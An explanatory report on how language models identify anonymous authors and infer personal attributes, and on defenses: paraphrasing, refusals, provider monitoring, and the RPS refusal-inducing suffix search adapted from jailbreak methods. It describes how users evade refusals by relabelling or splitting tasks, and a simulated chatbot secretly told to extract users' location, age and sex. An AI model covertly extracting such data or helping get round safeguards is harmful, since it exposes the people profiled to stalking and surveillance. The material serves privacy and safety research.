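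Wen and Li then masked named entities, such as places and organizations, in a sample of interviews where attackers could identify the person before masking. At least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample. This figure doesn't apply to all 822 interviews.

Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved average accuracy, but several models that reason before answering treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. Planting false details has this weakness in general, since an attacker may ignore one that doesn't fit the rest of the text.

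Adding privacy instructions to the attacking model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a request) had the largest effect, reducing accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search, and 58% still described what set the person apart. An attacker who controls the system prompt can also leave out the privacy instructions.

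Some models can recognize an author from a single text, without web search or a list of candidates. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Recognition seems to depend on how much of a person's other writing the model saw in training. Fable named the accounts behind 69% of comments by Redditors with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by Redditors who had been inactive there.

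Both content and style can reveal who wrote a text. Fable identified the reviewer of a paper on economic growth and wellbeing, citing the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist view of the subject, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. An editor can standardize the spelling and syntax, but the specialist view is part of the review's content. Reviewers also tend to cite their own papers. Fable named 80% of the public reviewers who did so and 17% of those who didn't.

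Desai and colleagues tested how much the topic alone reveals about who wrote a paper. For each of 34 new research papers, they asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two people who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and tried to identify the author, it succeeded for 76%.

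The team also tested paraphrasing as a defense. They asked Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style less identifiable while preserving the content and meaning. It rewrote each text twice, and the table gives the average accuracy for the two versions.

| Type of text | Attacker | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | about 41% | about 15% |
| Public peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 21–24% | about 15% |
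| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Paraphrasing helped most with private peer reviews, though only six people wrote them. It barely protected research papers, probably because it keeps their questions, methods and citations. A review discusses someone else's work, so identifying the reviewer may depend more on style. Well-known authors remained easy to recognize. Of 34 stories by writers whom Opus rated as very familiar, it named the author of 32 before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

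These results don't show how well adversarial anonymization would work against the same models. The attacking models named people rather than inferring attributes, and Argon received no feedback about which clues had revealed an author's identity. Such feedback helped considerably when Staab and colleagues tried to hide attributes, so it might help here. But the anonymizer would then have to change what authors say as well as how they say it, which could defeat the purpose of writing a peer review or research paper.

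## Refusals and monitoring by model providers

Most people never edit their posts for privacy, so rewriting does not protect them. A provider, the company that trains a model or serves it to users, could protect them by making the model refuse to infer personal attributes. That would also cover comments that people posted years ago and strangers have since copied. Deleting old comments offers less protection than it used to because, as Desai and colleagues point out, it does not remove them from the weights of existing models.

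Users can do even less to protect themselves from a chatbot designed to extract personal information. In 2023, Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out where the user lived and the user's age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations with 20 invented users, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. A real user would see only small talk, but the company that provides the model also receives the hidden instruction, so it is in a much better position to intervene.

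### How often models refuse

In their main experiment, Staab and colleagues asked nine models from four companies to infer the attributes of Reddit users. Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so a filter for those subjects may have caused them. Such a filter would not stop a model from inferring where someone lives from an ordinary comment, like a complaint about a hook turn. The researchers were not surprised that the models rarely refused, since developers had mostly trained them to avoid directly harmful or offensive answers. They shared their results with all four companies before publishing.

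Three years later, models still seldom refuse to name the person who wrote a text, which is a more intrusive request. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models that Desai and colleagues tested, but on fewer than 2% of documents, counting both written refusals and responses that the provider blocked. Anthropic blocked 24 of Fable's responses, 20 of them about published peer reviews.

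Fable also answered "anonymous" 151 times, usually because it found too little evidence. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person. Counting every kind of non-answer, Fable named nobody for 6.9% of documents.

Those figures come from requests sent through the API, the interface that lets developers connect their own software to a model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (about 26%), compared with 14 of the same comments through the API. Anthropic blocked three of those 14, and Fable declined the other 11 in writing.

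The model was the same, so its training alone can't explain the gap. A likely cause is the material that Claude Code adds to the user's request, including standing instructions for programming work. These set the model up as a programming assistant, and unmasking Reddit users may not fit that role. The added material can also include account details. In an early run, Claude Code quoted the account holder's e-mail address when asked who had written one of that person's own texts. Anthropic may also filter the two routes differently. Either way, an attacker can pick the route with fewer refusals, just as they can leave out the privacy instructions that Wen and Li tested.

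### Why providers can't simply refuse more

People can ask a model to infer an author's attributes for very different reasons. A forum moderator may want to know whether a commenter is a child, a linguist may want to study how slang varies with age, and a shop owner may want to know who writes the shop's reviews. A stalker can make the same request, and a model that sees only the text and the question can't distinguish between these users.

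Desai and colleagues' prompts show how closely an ordinary request can resemble an intrusive one. In their first prompt, they ask whether a person or an AI wrote a text, which a teacher might reasonably ask about an essay. With minor changes, the same prompt becomes a request to identify which person wrote it.

A blanket refusal to infer personal attributes would also disable adversarial anonymization, because someone checking their own comment before posting it sends much the same request as someone investigating a stranger. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* that providers cannot solve the problem by making models worse at inference, because the reasoning ability behind it also makes the models useful.

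An attacker can also split the work into steps that each look harmless, so a model that handles only one step has little basis for refusing. Summarizing an interview and searching the web for a scientist with a certain background are both routine tasks. Lermen and colleagues' agent worked in stages like these on partly redacted interviews with scientists. It identified at least 9 of 33 people without special tricks to get past safeguards, according to The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*.

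Refusals also protect people only from those who use the provider's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware with whatever instructions they like, and train it further if it refuses. Such models were already good enough for attribute inference in 2023, when the largest Llama 2 model got 66% of the PersonalReddit attributes right, compared with 85.5% for GPT-4.

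Open-weight models have been much worse at recognizing authors from memory. Desai and colleagues included only one in that part of their study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which named the reviewer for 5.4% of the ICML reviews, about a tenth of Fable's rate. So for now, refusals by the leading providers could do a lot to protect an anonymous reviewer, but much less to protect a commenter who wants to hide a home town.

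### Watching accounts

A provider can also review all of an account's activity over several weeks, which may reveal a purpose that no single request does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several involving surveillance. Anthropic bans the accounts and uses what it learns to detect similar activity.

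Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) lists people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran among these users. In Mali, a single consultant for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects mobile phone data. Building such a system involves a lot of ordinary programming, so a model that judges one request at a time could easily miss the system's purpose.

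A case from the Central African Republic shows both what refusals can do and how people get around them. A Russian-speaking user there ran a propaganda operation through a local radio station and kept updated records on opposition politicians. The user asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. The user also had Claude score the station's staff on political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the user gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scoring.

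Anthropic eventually removed the account, but it learned of the operation through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. It built automated detection for this pattern of behavior only afterwards. The case is therefore weaker evidence that monitoring works than one Anthropic's own systems had found.

In another case, one person used Claude to build a platform that combined tens of millions of rows of data, including national health identifiers and stolen records. Visitors could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic calls this one of the clearest cases it has seen of AI-assisted programming being used in "a mass attack on privacy". The platform still went online on the dark web, so monitoring did not protect the people listed in it.

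Users who expect monitoring can make it harder. Some users in Anthropic's cases rotated accounts or used services that masked their location, and one group of criminals worked for about three weeks with an access key stolen from another customer. A careful profiler could also divide the work between several providers so that none of them sees all of it. Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate what share of such operations it catches. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because the provider has to analyze what they write.

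### Text that makes the attacker's model refuse

Writers can also trigger refusals themselves. In a method called RPS, Yan and colleagues add a short string of text to a comment to make a model refuse to infer anything about the writer. They combine RPS with TRACE, a version of adversarial anonymization. RPS uses a technique that other researchers had developed for the opposite purpose, jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

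The program starts with a handwritten suffix and places it after the comment, inside a typical request to infer an attribute. It then replaces a few tokens (words or pieces of words) with random ones and checks whether a refusal has become more likely. If so, it keeps the change. Many refusals begin with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so the program only has to look at the first two tokens of the answer, y₁ and y₂. It searches for the suffix s with the highest score:

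J(s) = log p(y₁ = "I") + β · log p(y₂ is "cannot" or "apologize", given y₁ = "I")

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a token, and β, set to 5, gives the second token more weight. The search first works on "I" alone until its probability reaches 80%. It then works on the second token until its probability reaches 55% or the program runs out of attempts. Each attempt takes little compute because the model doesn't write a full answer. A suffix that works for one comment often works for others, immediately or after a few more changes.

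TRACE rewrites the comment before the program adds the suffix. It follows the loop of Staab and colleagues but also gives the anonymizer a list of the words that a model attended to most when making the inference, and a step-by-step account of how the inference follows from the text. The table shows attacker accuracy on synthetic Reddit comments, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting.

| Attacker model | Original text | Original loop | Suffix only | TRACE and suffix |
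|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 53.7% | 23.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 56.2% | 23.0% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 57.1% | 18.7% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 49.7% | 21.9% | 6.5% | 2.9% |

The suffix accounts for nearly all of the effect here. But in these figures every refusal counts as a failure for the attacker, who could still guess. When Yan and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess, the rates in the last column rose to between 13% and 14%. An attacker who sees a refusal also knows that something has gone wrong and can try another model.

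The search needs the attacked model's next-token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these, but the team could not do so for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it tested only TRACE on them. With GPT-4o as both anonymizer and attacker, TRACE did no better than the original loop on these comments (26.7% for TRACE, 25.7% for the loop). It did better than the loop on SynthPAI, the other synthetic collection (33.9% against 41.9%).

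A writer rarely knows which model an attacker will use. A suffix made for the smaller Llama 2 model also lowered the accuracy of the larger one. Suffixes that worked on three Llama models at once lowered accuracy to 0% on one newer model and 6.9% on another, but all five models belong to the same family.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still inferred the attribute after starting its response with a refusal. For such models, the team instead searched for suffixes that produce a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. This cut Qwen2.5's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%. Like IncogniText, this method misleads the attacker, but it doesn't add a false story to the comment.

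An attacker can also delete the whole suffix, which restores the original text with all its clues because RPS leaves the comment itself unchanged. Yan and colleagues tested two kinds of partial removal. Cutting between 8 and 64 characters from the end raised accuracy from 1.7% to 27.4% on the smaller Llama 2 model, but only from 0% to 0.8% on Llama 3.1. Having GPT-4o first remove anything that looked unnatural raised accuracy to 23.6% and 33.9%, respectively. The string also works at the beginning or in the middle of a comment, where it is harder to cut off blindly. If the attacker finds it, any remaining protection has to come from the rewriting.

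Human readers also see the string, which may look odd in a forum post because it is partly random. The team reports 98% similarity in meaning between the original and protected comments, but that figure doesn't measure how odd the string looks. The experiments tested only requests to infer attributes, so they don't show whether the string would also stop a model from translating the comment for a reader.

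In *Data Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), Agnew, Jiang and colleagues had already proposed altering a text to block a model's inferences. In tests by Yan and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, this defense modestly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the synthetic comments, from 71.2% to 65.0%. On a small set of real Reddit comments, two of six attackers became more accurate.

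### Dossiers from public sources

Protecting one comment does little against an attacker who can gather information from the whole web. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from online sources that anyone can query. They tested it on people who had agreed to be investigated.

In one experiment, the agents answered intrusive questions about the volunteers' families, relationships and locations as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports costs of $16 for the AI and nearly $300 for the investigators.

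In another study, volunteers read the dossiers about themselves. The agent had profiled about 140 people, and 89 of them read their dossiers in full, according to 爱范儿. A dossier cost about $100 and averaged 12,800 words. Readers rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work. Volunteers may have more or less about them online than other people do, so the results may not hold for everyone.

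The agent inferred several of the findings rather than looking them up. It worked out one home address from a family's e-mail domain, which contained an abbreviation of the street name and the house number. "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet", the participant said. The agent also placed two of another participant's relationships on a timeline and found that they overlapped, which exposed an affair. A third participant was surprised that the agent had found their father, since neither of them had ever mentioned the connection publicly. Editing one's own posts can't prevent a discovery like that, because the evidence may come from what other people have published.

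The underlying models' safeguards, if any, did not stop the agent from producing these dossiers, though the volunteers had consented. Paleka and colleagues call for legal limits, arguing that the cost of investigating someone protected most people online and that AI agents are removing this protection.

Courts have recognized that collecting public facts can violate privacy. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debts from its search results, even though the notice was public. US courts have treated long-term tracking of a person's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment, even if anyone could have observed each movement.

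A law against compiling such dossiers could apply to people whichever model they use, including the open-weight models that refusals and monitoring don't cover. It would be hard to enforce against someone who compiles them in private. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't protect people from a private stalker. Governments are also among those who stand to gain the most from cheap profiling, and a state that wants to watch its critics, as in the cases Axios reported, has little reason to outlaw the practice.
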